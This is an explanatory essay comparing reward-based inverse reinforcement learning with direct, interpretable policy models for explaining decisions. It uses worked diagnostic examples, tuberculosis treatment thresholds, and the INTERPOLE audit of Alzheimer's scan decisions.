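# Inverse reinforcement learning and transparency: explaining behaviour by rewards or by actions

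## Rewards, policies and what it means to explain behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, such that the recorded behaviour looks like a good way of accumulating reward over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem with two uses in mind. An engineer could use the inferred reward to teach a machine a skill that people already have, and a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is maximising.

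The scientist is treating the reward function as an explanation of behaviour, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good one. Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, argue that it is not, because a reward function describes the task, while the reader they have in mind wants to know why the agent took each action. They prefer to describe the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Nearly all the terms needed to follow this dispute come from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which somebody supplies the reward and a computer has to find the behaviour.

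### From reward to behaviour

A doctor sees a patient who is equally likely to be healthy or sick. The only test available is wrong 40% of the time, whichever condition the patient has. At each step the doctor can run the test, declare the patient healthy, or treat the patient. Either of the last two ends the case, and the patient's condition doesn't change before then. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a diagnosis task with these odds and error rates.

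The *state* is the condition of the world, here whether the patient is healthy or sick. An *action* is what the doctor does, and an *observation* is what the doctor sees, here a positive or negative test result. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions change the state and produce observations. Testing does not change the patient's condition, so the dynamics here depend only on the test's error rate. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. The *reward function* scores each action in each state, and the theory assumes that the agent wants to maximise the sum of these scores. Together, these form a Markov decision process (MDP) if what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

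Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that this is equivalent to assuming the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

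The doctor never sees the state, only test results that are often wrong. The name for this condition is *partial observability*, and the usual way to cope with it is to keep a *belief*: a probability for each hidden state, given everything seen and done so far. If b is the old belief, a the action and z the observation, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

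where T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of then observing z, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a patient who starts at 50%, a positive result gives 0.6 × 0.5 for sick against 0.4 × 0.5 for healthy, and the belief in sickness goes to 60%. A second positive takes it to 69%. A negative would have brought it back to 50%, because errors are equally common in both directions, so all that counts is how far one kind of result leads the other. More generally, Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief holds everything in the past that bears on the present state. A policy can therefore be a rule from beliefs to actions, and nothing is lost by forgetting the details.

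*Planning* means computing a policy from a reward function and the dynamics. A standard method, value iteration, works backwards. It finds the best action when one step remains, uses the resulting values to find the best action when two steps remain, and continues until further steps make almost no difference.

Suppose the doctor's reward is −1 for each test, −50 for a wrong final decision (treating a healthy patient or sending a sick one home) and 0 for a right one, with no discounting. The two mistakes are equally bad, so the policies worth comparing are those that keep testing until one result outnumbers the other by some fixed amount.

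| Lead at which the doctor stops | Average number of tests | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (decide at once) | 0 | 50% | −25.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | −21.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 31% | −19.2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 23% | −19.6 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 16% | −21.6 |

The best policy is to stop at a lead of two. Waiting for a lead of three prevents some mistakes, but the extra tests reduce the total reward by slightly more than those mistakes would have. If the penalty for a wrong decision doubles to 100, the best lead becomes four.

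The best policy depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a problem similar to the doctor's, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening gives a reward of −1, opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Opening either door restarts the game. If listening is right 85% of the time, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. With the same rewards, if listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

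### From behaviour back to a reward or a policy

An outsider who studies real doctors faces the reverse problem, with records of tests and decisions but no reward function. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes both directions in general terms. In the forward problem, a planner turns parameters into behaviour. The parameters may include a reward function, a discount factor, or the agent's own (possibly mistaken) beliefs about the dynamics. The inverse problem is to find the parameters from the behaviour.

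IRL and imitation learning are both inverse problems. An analyst who uses IRL looks for a reward function under which the decisions in the files look optimal, or nearly so. If the doctor always stops at a lead of two and the analyst knows the test's error rate, the analyst could report a penalty of 50. A penalty of 40 would fit equally well, so the analyst cannot assume *identifiability*, the property that the data single out one answer.

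An analyst who uses *imitation learning* wants a policy that reproduces the recorded actions. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the next action from the history of results. The analyst need not assume that the doctor plans well or has anything like a reward function in mind.

Jarrett and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between descriptive models, which capture behaviour as it is, and normative models, which specify what optimal behaviour would be. A cloned policy is purely descriptive. IRL combines the two, since it describes what somebody did by inferring a goal for which those actions would have been optimal.

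Much of the work on both techniques has aimed to copy experts, with little or no attention to explanation. Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. Writing its reward function by hand would mean deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, so the engineer collects data from human drivers and infers the weights. Planning with the inferred reward then produces a policy for the car. This kind of project, which aims to match the expert's performance, is called *apprenticeship learning*. Jarrett and colleagues observe that in most such work the reward function is a mathematical intermediate step towards a good copy of the expert, so it needs little scrutiny.

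A cloned policy can be just as unhelpful to read, because a large neural network may predict the doctor's next action very well and still be opaque. *Interpretable policy learning* is imitation learning that also requires the fitted policy to have a form a person can read.

### Two explanations of one doctor

A *task-level explanation* describes what the agent is trying to achieve, usually as a reward function. For the doctor, it might be "The doctor wants to avoid wrong final decisions and considers each one fifty times as bad as running a test."

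An *action-level explanation* states which observations or beliefs lead to which actions, such as "The doctor treats once the probability of sickness reaches 69%, declares the patient healthy once it falls to 31%, and keeps testing in between." The beliefs at which the most likely action changes form the *decision boundary*.

Both sentences are true of the same doctor. A reader can work out the action-level sentence from the task-level one and the test's error rate, as the table above does. But the task-level sentence doesn't give the 69% figure itself, and the action-level sentence leaves out how bad a mistake is. Which sentence makes the doctor more transparent depends on what the transparency is for.

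### What people mean by transparency

Explainability has no agreed definition. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that some researchers define it as the degree to which a person can understand an agent's decision, and others as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Understanding is itself ambiguous, since a person can understand an agent's goal without being able to explain a particular action.

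Prediction is the easiest of these to measure. Someone who can predict the doctor's behaviour knows that the doctor will order another test after one positive result. Researchers evaluate learned policies in much the same way, by how well they predict the actions that the agent took. This measure is called *action-matching*, and a black-box policy can score very well on it.

A patient's family may be quite sure that the doctor is trying to avoid a mistake and still not know whether there will be another test tomorrow. But knowing the doctor's purpose lets them ask whether they share the doctor's priorities, for instance whether one wrong decision really is as bad as fifty tests.

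A reviewer may also want to audit a single past decision. Suppose a doctor declared a patient healthy after one negative result, when the probability of sickness was 40%. This doctor normally tests again at that probability, so the decision was out of character and a reviewer may want to ask about it. Hüyük and colleagues have this sort of use in mind for medicine. They ask which actions are more or less likely in a given situation, and why, and they want a description that identifies the factors behind individual decisions. For that, a reviewer needs to reconstruct what the doctor believed at the time and know how the doctor usually responds to such a belief. To call the decision a mistake, the reviewer also needs some view of how bad errors are compared with the burden of more testing.

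### Single actions, whole policies and the surveys

An explanation can also be local, accounting for an agent's choice of action, or global, describing the policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives these as the common terms. "The doctor treated her because two positive results had brought the probability to 69%" is local, and the complete rule with both thresholds is global. When the rule is short enough to read, one can explain any action by looking up the case in it. When the policy is a large neural network, one may have to settle for a local explanation, such as a map of the parts of an image that most affected the choice.

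Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning disagree on where rewards belong. Qing and colleagues use separate branches for methods that explain the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Saulières, in a survey that first appeared in 2025, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: a policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. Interpretable policies are the largest group at the policy level, with 88 works. In 54 of these, researchers learn a readable policy directly, and in the other 34 they fit a readable approximation to an opaque policy. Interpretable reward functions are also at the policy level, under the heading "Human-readable MDP", along with readable states and dynamics. Fourteen works in that group make only the reward function interpretable, and some of them write it as a small decision tree.

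The term "action-level" has two meanings here. Saulières uses it for methods that explain a single choice, and classes a readable policy as policy-level because the policy is the main product and the explanation of any one action follows from it. In the sense defined above, a readable policy is an action-level explanation because it connects beliefs or observations to actions.

Saulières's survey also includes a technique that uses rewards to explain single actions, called reward decomposition. It splits the reward into parts that a person can understand and compares the available actions on each part. For the doctor, the parts would be the cost of testing and the cost of mistakes. After one positive result, treating at once has an expected cost of 20 in mistakes and nothing in tests. Continuing to a lead of two has an expected cost of 15.4 in mistakes and 2.8 in tests, a total of 18.2, so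 the doctor tests again. A reward function can therefore help explain a single action once someone has done the planning that turns it into expected costs.

Most of the surveyed work concerns artificial agents that learned from a reward their designers had written down. A human doctor has no such written reward, so any reward function attributed to the doctor is a hypothesis. The number of papers on each kind of explanation also does not show which kind works better, since only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within the field compare their explanations with those from another method.

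## The argument that a reward function explains actions only indirectly

Hüyük and colleagues object to the "indirect, task-level nature of reward functions". A reader who asks why a doctor ordered a test learns from IRL only what the doctor was trying to achieve, and must work out how that goal led to the test. They also object that IRL assumes the agent is optimal for some reward function of a kind the analyst chose in advance, and that the standard methods for partial observability assume the agent's beliefs are correct. An analyst could infer the beliefs along with the reward, but Hüyük and colleagues prove that the calculations this needs are at least as hard as planning under partial observability, which can be very hard.

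Indirectness is the only objection that applies to every reward function, including one that an agent has written down and disclosed. The other objections concern the difficulty of inferring rewards from behaviour.

### Two doctors with the same rewards

Suppose the doctor from the earlier example has a new reward function. Declaring a patient healthy gives a reward of +10 if the patient is healthy and −30 if the patient is sick. Treating the patient gives 0 either way. The doctor can order at most one more test, which gives a reward of −1.

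Let h be the doctor's belief that the patient is healthy. Declaring the patient healthy has an expected payoff of

10h − 30(1 − h) = 40h − 30

and treating has a payoff of 0. Without a test, then, the doctor should declare the patient healthy if h is above 75% and treat otherwise.

The test is wrong 40% of the time, so it comes back negative for 60% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones. A doctor who orders it, then treats after a positive result and declares the patient healthy after a negative one, can expect

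−1 + 10 × 0.6h − 30 × 0.4(1 − h) = 18h − 13

Testing is better than treating at once if h, the doctor's belief that the patient is healthy, is above 13/18, or about 72%. It is better than declaring the patient healthy at once if 18h − 13 > 40h − 30, so h must be below 17/22, or about 77%. The doctor therefore tests only when h is between about 72% and 77%.

Hüyük and colleagues also simulated a doctor who overrates the test and thinks that it misses only 20% of sick patients. With the same payoffs, and the same 40% rate of false alarms, this doctor expects a test to be worth

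−1 + 10 × 0.6h − 30 × 0.2(1 − h) = 12h − 7

The same two comparisons now give 7/12 and 23/28, so the mistaken doctor tests between about 58% and 82%.

| Belief in health | Declare healthy | Treat | Test and follow the result (well-informed doctor) | Test and follow the result (mistaken doctor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −6.0 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 70% | −2.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
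| 80% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 85% | 4.0 | 0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

At 70%, the well-informed doctor treats. The mistaken doctor orders a test, expecting it to be worth 1.4 when it is really worth −0.4.

Both doctors have the same reward table, with the values +10, −30, 0 and −1, and neither band appears in it. A reviewer with only those numbers can't tell that the two doctors would handle the same patient differently. Even though this is about as small as a planning problem gets, a reviewer who also knows what each doctor believes about the test still has to do the algebra to find the bands.

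*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews medicine's version of this calculation, the threshold approach of Pauker and Kassirer. The approach uses the accuracy of a test, and the value of treating or not treating people with and without a disease, to calculate the two probabilities of disease between which the test is worth doing. The formulas in the review don't include a penalty for testing. For the well-informed doctor they would give a band from 67% to 82%, so a penalty of 1 per test removes about two thirds of the band, which few people would guess from looking at the rewards.

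### When the step from reward to action is short

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), which presents a method for describing a policy as a decision tree, raises the same objection to planning. It says that the need for a black-box algorithm to get a policy out of a reward "obscures how observations affect action choice", even when the reward itself is easy to read. It then makes a similar point about the method of Hüyük and colleagues, which describes the policy as a rule that maps beliefs to actions. A reader of such a rule still has to work out how a test result changes the belief. So an action-level explanation can be indirect too, though it involves one step fewer.

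The indirectness matters more when the planning is harder. Without the test, the doctor's policy follows almost immediately from the reward table, with a threshold of 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. More generally, rewards explain actions more directly in contextual bandits, which are problems where an action has no effect on later situations. Exploration aside, the agent picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics, a reader who knows the weights can score each option and see which scores highest. Hüyük has also used rewards in this way, as first author of *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021), which describes behaviour through the rewards an agent appears to pursue.

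At the other extreme, the policy itself may be unreadable. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) recounts a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that optimal policies under partial observability can be too long to write down in polynomial space, unless two classes of computational problem turn out to be the same. For such a problem, a short reward function and a description of the dynamics could be the only compact account of optimal behaviour. This matters less for human doctors, whose policies are presumably short enough for them to remember.

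### An older complaint about unreadable rewards

Some years earlier, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had reported the criticism that human instructors can find reward functions difficult to understand and correct. They cite a paper that they wrote with Thomas Arnold about teaching ethics to machines. Instead of a reward function, they propose inferring a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "p is always true" or "p stays true until q happens". People may well find that easier to read than a list of numbers, but it is still a task-level explanation. An agent has to plan in order to satisfy the formula, and a reader who wants to predict what the agent will do has to plan as well.

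Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, have a somewhat different worry. They want a machine that can account for itself to the people around it, with reasons and norms that those people can inspect and change, and they say that a machine trained by IRL might know "what to do, but not why to do it". Both they and Hüyük and colleagues think a bare reward function is a poor explanation, but Hüyük and colleagues want more detail about what the agent does in each situation. A decision boundary would not give Arnold and colleagues the reasons they are asking for. Arnold and colleagues also argue from examples, and do not report any experiment on whether people find rewards hard to read.

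### Assuming that the agent is optimal

An analyst who assumes that a doctor is optimal can badly misread what the doctor cares about. Tuberculosis (TB) provides a case with numbers. In the simplest version of the threshold approach, there is no further test, and a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds

H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues review, 28 health professionals put their own threshold for treating TB at 52.5%. But when the researchers worked out a threshold from the professionals' estimates of the factors involved, it came to 2.8%. In a study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the corresponding figures were 25% and 2.9%.

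Someone applying IRL to the Rwandan threshold of 52.5% would infer that H is slightly larger than B, meaning that these professionals consider it a little worse to treat a healthy person than to leave a sick one untreated. But the professionals' own estimates imply that failing to treat a sick person is about 35 times worse. De Rooij and colleagues think the discrepancy arises when people combine the factors into a threshold, because thresholds calculated from the professionals' estimates are similar to those calculated from the published literature.

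A defender of rewards could reply that the calculation left out regret, which can be included in a reward function. Doctors may particularly regret harming a patient through a treatment that turns out to have been unnecessary. Including regret and costs raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%, and made no such difference in the South Asian study. Also, people stated their thresholds when asked, and they may treat actual patients differently.

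The assumption also requires that the right reward be among those the analyst considers. Arnold and colleagues give an example that amounts to an agent walking back and forth between two rooms through a corridor. When it enters the corridor from one room, it should leave for the other. If the analyst considers only rewards that depend on where the agent is and what it does there, every such reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same exit from the corridor, which is wrong half the time. A reward that makes both exits equally good is consistent with the agent's walk, but it gives the agent no reason to alternate. Arnold and colleagues mention that including the previous room in the state solves the problem, but point out that somebody has to decide which parts of the past to include, because IRL does not determine this.

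Analysts can respond to both halves of the argument and still use rewards. They can enlarge the state, add terms to the reward, or allow for mistakes. For mistakes, they commonly assume that the agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. But *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which discusses IRL as a way of teaching machines what people want, notes that although researchers have relaxed some assumptions about human rationality, the problem becomes impossible to solve in full generality. To infer a goal from actions, an analyst has to assume something about how the person turns goals into actions.

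### Assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct

The standard methods for partial observability assume that the agent updates its beliefs using the true dynamics. This assumption can mislead an analyst studying the mistaken doctor. Suppose the analyst knows how likely each patient was to be healthy before the test, perhaps from the prevalence of the disease in the patient's age group. The analyst sees the doctor test every patient whose probability of being healthy was between 58% and 82%, and assumes that the doctor knows the test's real error rate.

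No payoffs fit this behaviour. A test that costs something is worth ordering only if the result could change the decision, and one result from this test multiplies or divides the odds of health by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Whatever the payoffs, the odds at the top of a testing band can therefore be at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the odds at the bottom. The mistaken doctor's band runs from odds of 1.4 to 1 up to 4.6 to 1, a factor of about 3.3. A doctor who enjoyed testing would test everybody, so that doesn't explain the band either. An IRL method that allows for random mistakes would still produce some reward function, but it would attribute the effects of a consistent false belief about the test to such mistakes.

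This fault also lies in the method, and researchers have built other methods without it. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes, with only an ambiguous colour cue about whether a box contains any. The animal had several false beliefs. For instance, it believed that food appeared in one box with a probability of 20% per time step, when the real probability was 15%. The researchers inferred the animal's rewards and false beliefs together from what it saw and did. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. They call such an agent "rational but not optimal" because it does the best thing according to a flawed model of the world.

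This is partly a concession in the dispute about transparency, because these methods explain behaviour by a reward and a set of beliefs, and the two doctors differ only in their beliefs.

### The cost of inferring rewards and beliefs together

Hüyük and colleagues considered this kind of joint inference but decided against it because of their Proposition 1. The proposition concerns an analyst who fits the model by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. The parameters include the reward function and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics.

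To connect rewards to actions, the analyst needs the agent's q-values. The q-value q(b, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a when its belief is b and carries on sensibly from there. The model agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its q-value, so better actions are more likely. Taking γ as the discount factor and b′ as the belief after the next observation, the q-values satisfy

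q(b, a) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of being at b′

The value of b′ depends on the q-values there, so q appears on both sides of the equation. The planning problem is to find a function q that satisfies the equation at every belief the agent might reach.

Now let θ be one of the parameters, such as the share of sick patients that the doctor thinks the test misses. The analyst needs the gradient of each q-value, which is the rate at which it changes with θ. Call this g(b, a). Differentiating the equation for q gives, in outline,

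g(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ × expected g at b′

where c(b, a) collects the direct effects of θ on the immediate reward, on the chances of each observation, and on the belief that follows. This has the same form as the equation for q, with c where the reward was. Like q, the gradient is a fixed point, a function that the right-hand side of its own equation reproduces. To find it, the analyst has to solve something like a second planning problem, and c already contains values from the original one. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that computing the gradient is "at least as hard as solving POMDPs", which are partially observable Markov decision processes, the formal name for problems like the doctor's. Their own method avoids q-values by fitting the decision boundaries directly.

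Planning from a reward function is manageable if the agent can see the state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a running time of about K⁴ for a problem with K states, K actions and K time steps. When the agent can't see the state, the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Twenty tests with two possible results each produce over a million histories. Exact planning is then PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Some open-ended problems without discounting are even harder. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can always estimate an agent's best chance of reaching a goal, even to within one third.

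These are worst cases. The doctor's problem is easy because a single number sums up the whole history. Theorists have also found algorithms that take much less than exponential time for some kinds of problem, such as those where the observations are informative enough about the hidden state.

Approximation also helps. Wu and colleagues divide the range of possible beliefs into a limited number of bins, so they can find the gradient by solving a set of linear equations. They argue that this is realistic because an animal can hardly tell 70% confidence from 80%. But narrow bands can disappear. If the bins are ten percentage points wide, the well-informed doctor's testing band, from 72% to 77%, could fit inside a single bin. Kwon and colleagues do the most demanding computation in advance, by training neural networks to act well across a range of possible rewards and internal models. They then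 search that range for the agent that best matches the recorded behaviour. Both groups recovered the rewards and beliefs of simulated agents, for which they knew the right answers.

Proposition 1 is a good reason to choose one fitting method over another, but it doesn't directly affect what a reader understands. A reward function is equally clear however long the computer took to find it. But the difficulty of planning does matter to the other complaints. If a problem is too hard for the analyst's computer, a reader can't work out the actions from the reward either, and it is hard to believe that a busy doctor has been solving it optimally.

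## Methods that describe the policy directly

INTERPOLE, a method by Hüyük and colleagues, takes records of what a doctor saw and did, plus a list of the conditions a patient might have. It produces a model with no reward function. One part of the model turns test results into beliefs, and the other turns beliefs into actions.

### How INTERPOLE models a doctor

The first part is the belief update described earlier, except that its probabilities and the starting belief now represent the doctor's own beliefs about how diseases develop and how often tests are wrong. Those beliefs may be false. If a doctor overrates a test, the analyst wants INTERPOLE to recover the error rate the doctor assumes rather than the real one.

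The list of conditions should also be the one the doctor uses. Hüyük and colleagues accept that the true biology may be arbitrarily complicated or impossible to discover, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the medical literature usually makes clear which conditions doctors think in terms of.

The second part is the policy. Each action has a point in the space of beliefs, called its mean vector μ, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose mean is nearest to the current belief:

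π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

Here ‖b − μₐ‖ is the straight-line distance between the belief and the mean. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the whole expression is called a softmax. The inverse temperature η sets how consistent the doctor is. At η = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very large values the doctor almost always takes the action whose mean is nearest the belief.

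A decision boundary lies where the belief is equally far from the two nearest means. With two possible conditions, a belief is a single number and a boundary is a threshold, such as 70%. With three, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one condition, and the boundaries are straight lines across the triangle.

### Two doctors and two negative tests

Take the test that is wrong 40% of the time, and two doctors who both start out 50% confident that the patient is healthy. Both see two negative results. The well-informed doctor knows that a negative comes up for 60% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones:

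healthy: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

sick: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

The belief in health is now 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The mistaken doctor thinks that the test misses only 20% of sick patients, so the second line becomes

sick: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

and the belief in health is 0.18/0.20, or 90%.

Now suppose both doctors have the same policy. The mean for declaring the patient healthy is at 90% belief in health, the mean for testing again is at 50%, and η is 10. (Treating would have its mean near the other end of the scale and hardly matters here.) A belief consists of two numbers, one for health and one for sickness, and each differs from the mean by the same amount. The squared distance is therefore twice the square of the difference in health. For the well-informed doctor,

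declare: exp(−10 × 2 × (0.692 − 0.9)²) ≈ 0.42

test: exp(−10 × 2 × (0.692 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.48

The chance of declaring is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.48), or about 47%. The mistaken doctor's belief is at the mean for declaring, so declaring gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and testing gets exp(−10 × 2 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.04. This doctor's chance of declaring is therefore 1/1.04, or about 96%.

| Negative results so far | Belief in health (well-informed) | Chance of declaring | Belief in health (mistaken) | Chance of declaring |
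|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 60% | 17% | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 47% | 90% | 96% |
| 3 | 77% | 76% | 96% | 99% |

An analyst who assumed the mistaken doctor's beliefs were correct would see the doctor nearly always stop by the second negative and conclude that the doctor needs only 69% confidence. When Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor with this false belief, a rival method that first estimated the test's real error rates made this mistake, putting the doctor's confidence threshold at about 70%. INTERPOLE found the correct figure of about 90%.

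Patients with mixed results help tell the two explanations apart. For the well-informed doctor, a negative and a positive cancel out. For the mistaken doctor, a negative multiplies the odds of health by 0.6/0.2, or 3, while a positive only halves them. After one of each, the mistaken doctor is 60% confident that the patient is healthy, and more inclined to stop than the well-informed doctor.

When two actions are compared, the squared terms in the softmax cancel. If h is the belief in health, the log odds of declaring rather than testing are 16 × (h − 0.7). The 0.7 is the boundary, halfway between the means, and the 16 is 4 times η times the gap of 0.4 between them. Cutting η to 1 and widening the gap to 4 around the same midpoint would therefore leave the policy unchanged. The means would then be 270% and −130%, which INTERPOLE allows, although nobody can hold such beliefs. This matters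 in practice because Hüyük and colleagues fixed η at 1 in their study of Alzheimer's patients, which had only two actions. Readers of such a model should look at where the boundary is and how sharp it is, and should not treat a mean as the doctor's typical belief.

### Fitting the model to records

INTERPOLE searches for the parameters that make the records most probable, allowing for any prior expectations about those parameters. The probability of each patient's record is the probability of the doctor's actions given the doctor's beliefs, multiplied by the probability of the test results.

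Suppose a doctor tests a patient, sees one negative result and declares the patient healthy. Under the policy above, the probability that the well-informed doctor takes these two actions, given that result, is 0.96 × 0.17, or about 16%. For the mistaken doctor, it is 0.96 × 0.69, or about 66%. The probability of a negative result is 50% under the well-informed doctor's picture and 40% under the mistaken one's. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions and the result gives about 8% for the well-informed doctor and 27% for the mistaken one, so this record favours the mistaken picture.

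The two factors favour different estimates here. The results came from the real test, so on average they fit its real error rates best. INTERPOLE in effect assumes that they came from the world as the doctor imagines it. This lets the results constrain the estimate when the actions are uninformative, but it also moves a mistaken doctor's estimated beliefs towards the truth. Hüyük and colleagues instead emphasise that an analyst who wanted the true dynamics would use the results alone, and that adding the actions lets the estimate differ from those dynamics.

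The patient's real condition never appears in the records, so INTERPOLE uses a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden quantities. It starts with a random guess at the parameters and then alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, the computer calculates the probability of each condition at each visit, given the patient's entire record. These probabilities differ from the doctor's beliefs, which use only the results so far. For example, if a patient's condition can't change and the patient has two negative results, the probability of health at the true error rates is 69% throughout, even before the first test, when the doctor's belief was still 50%. The doctor's actions don't affect this calculation, because the doctor chose them based on results already in the record.

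In the maximisation step, the computer adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the results and actions more probable. Changing the believed error rate changes every later belief, and therefore the probability of every later action. The computer tracks these effects as it would when training a recurrent neural network, treating each visit as a layer. The loop ends when no further adjustment helps.

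None of this requires planning, the obstacle that deterred Hüyük and colleagues from inferring rewards and beliefs together. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of patients and roughly with the square of the number of visits. The result is the most plausible account, within this kind of model, of how a doctor effectively behaves. Hüyük and colleagues don't claim that it reveals the doctor's real intentions.

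### An audit of Alzheimer's scans

Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE to the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research database. The decision was whether to order an MRI brain scan at each six-monthly visit, and the possible conditions were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Doctors always had a rating of the patient's symptoms, and if there was a scan, they also had the size of the hippocampus. The researchers sorted each measure into three bands. Their version of the database had 1,737 patients, and 1,626 remained after they removed visits with no rating or after a long gap, typically with three visits each.

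Hüyük and colleagues then used the fitted model to look for questionable decisions. They called a diagnosis belated if the doctor didn't order a scan at a visit where the model made a scan the more likely choice, and a scan at a later visit brought the doctor's estimated belief in some diagnosis to at least 90%. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit led to near-certainty of cognitive impairment, which they think the doctor could have reached 12 months earlier. About 6.5% of patients, or roughly a hundred people, had a belated diagnosis.

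The second part of the audit looked for scans that could not have taught the doctor much. A scan may leave a belief almost unchanged and still have been worth ordering, if another result would have changed it a lot. INTERPOLE estimates how the doctor responds to every possible result, so one can calculate what the doctor would have believed after a different one. One patient's last scan appeared redundant because it barely changed the doctor's belief, but a different result could have shifted that belief sharply towards impairment, which the patient's symptom ratings suggested.

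Hüyük and colleagues called a scan uninformative only if neither its actual result nor any alternative would have changed the belief significantly. They set the threshold for a significant change at half a standard deviation below the average change. About 19% of scans were uninformative by this definition, compared with 26% of scans among patients who had shown signs of impairment or dementia from their first visit.

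Both figures depend on what the scans were for. Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians about their method, and one rejected the premise of the questionnaire's example, writing that international guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of cognitive impairment, including ones that need surgery. In the example, a worsening symptom rating had made the condition apparent and had probably prompted the scan as well. If doctors use MRI this way, a scan that rules out a tumour is useful. But a tumour isn't among the model's three conditions, so the audit could easily count that scan as uninformative.

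"Belated" also means only that the scan came later than the fitted policy predicted. The model treats many doctors' decisions as if one doctor had made them, so it detects departures from common practice. The audit didn't examine whether an earlier scan would have helped the patient.

The breakdown by sex needs particular caution because the published numbers are inconsistent. In one table, 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men have belated diagnoses, which would make women about half of the patients affected, but in another table women are only 39% of them.

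Hüyük and colleagues suggest that INTERPOLE could also help make medical guidelines more precise. A guideline might tell doctors to order a second test if the risk of disease is "significant", and leave them to decide what counts as significant. INTERPOLE can represent such a guideline, and the fitted boundary between ordering the second test and stopping would show what level of risk doctors treat as significant.

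### POETREE: decision trees that change with the patient

Guidelines of this kind are often decision trees, and Pace and colleagues fit such a tree directly to the records. Their method, POETREE, uses questions about observations, such as a symptom rating, and does not explicitly represent a belief about the patient's condition.

An ordinary decision tree sends each patient left or right at every fork. POETREE uses a *soft* decision tree, in which each fork has a gating function that gives the probability of going right. The function adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the S-shaped logistic function σ. For example, let r be a symptom rating from 0 to 1, let v be 1 if the hippocampus is small and 0 otherwise, and let m be a number that summarises the patient's history. One gate might be

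probability of going right = σ(4r + v + 2m − 2)

A patient with r = 0.45, v = 1 and m = 0 has a total of 0.8 and goes right with a probability of 69%. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf has a fixed probability for every action, and the prediction comes from the leaf the patient is most likely to reach. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient methods can train the tree as they would a neural network.

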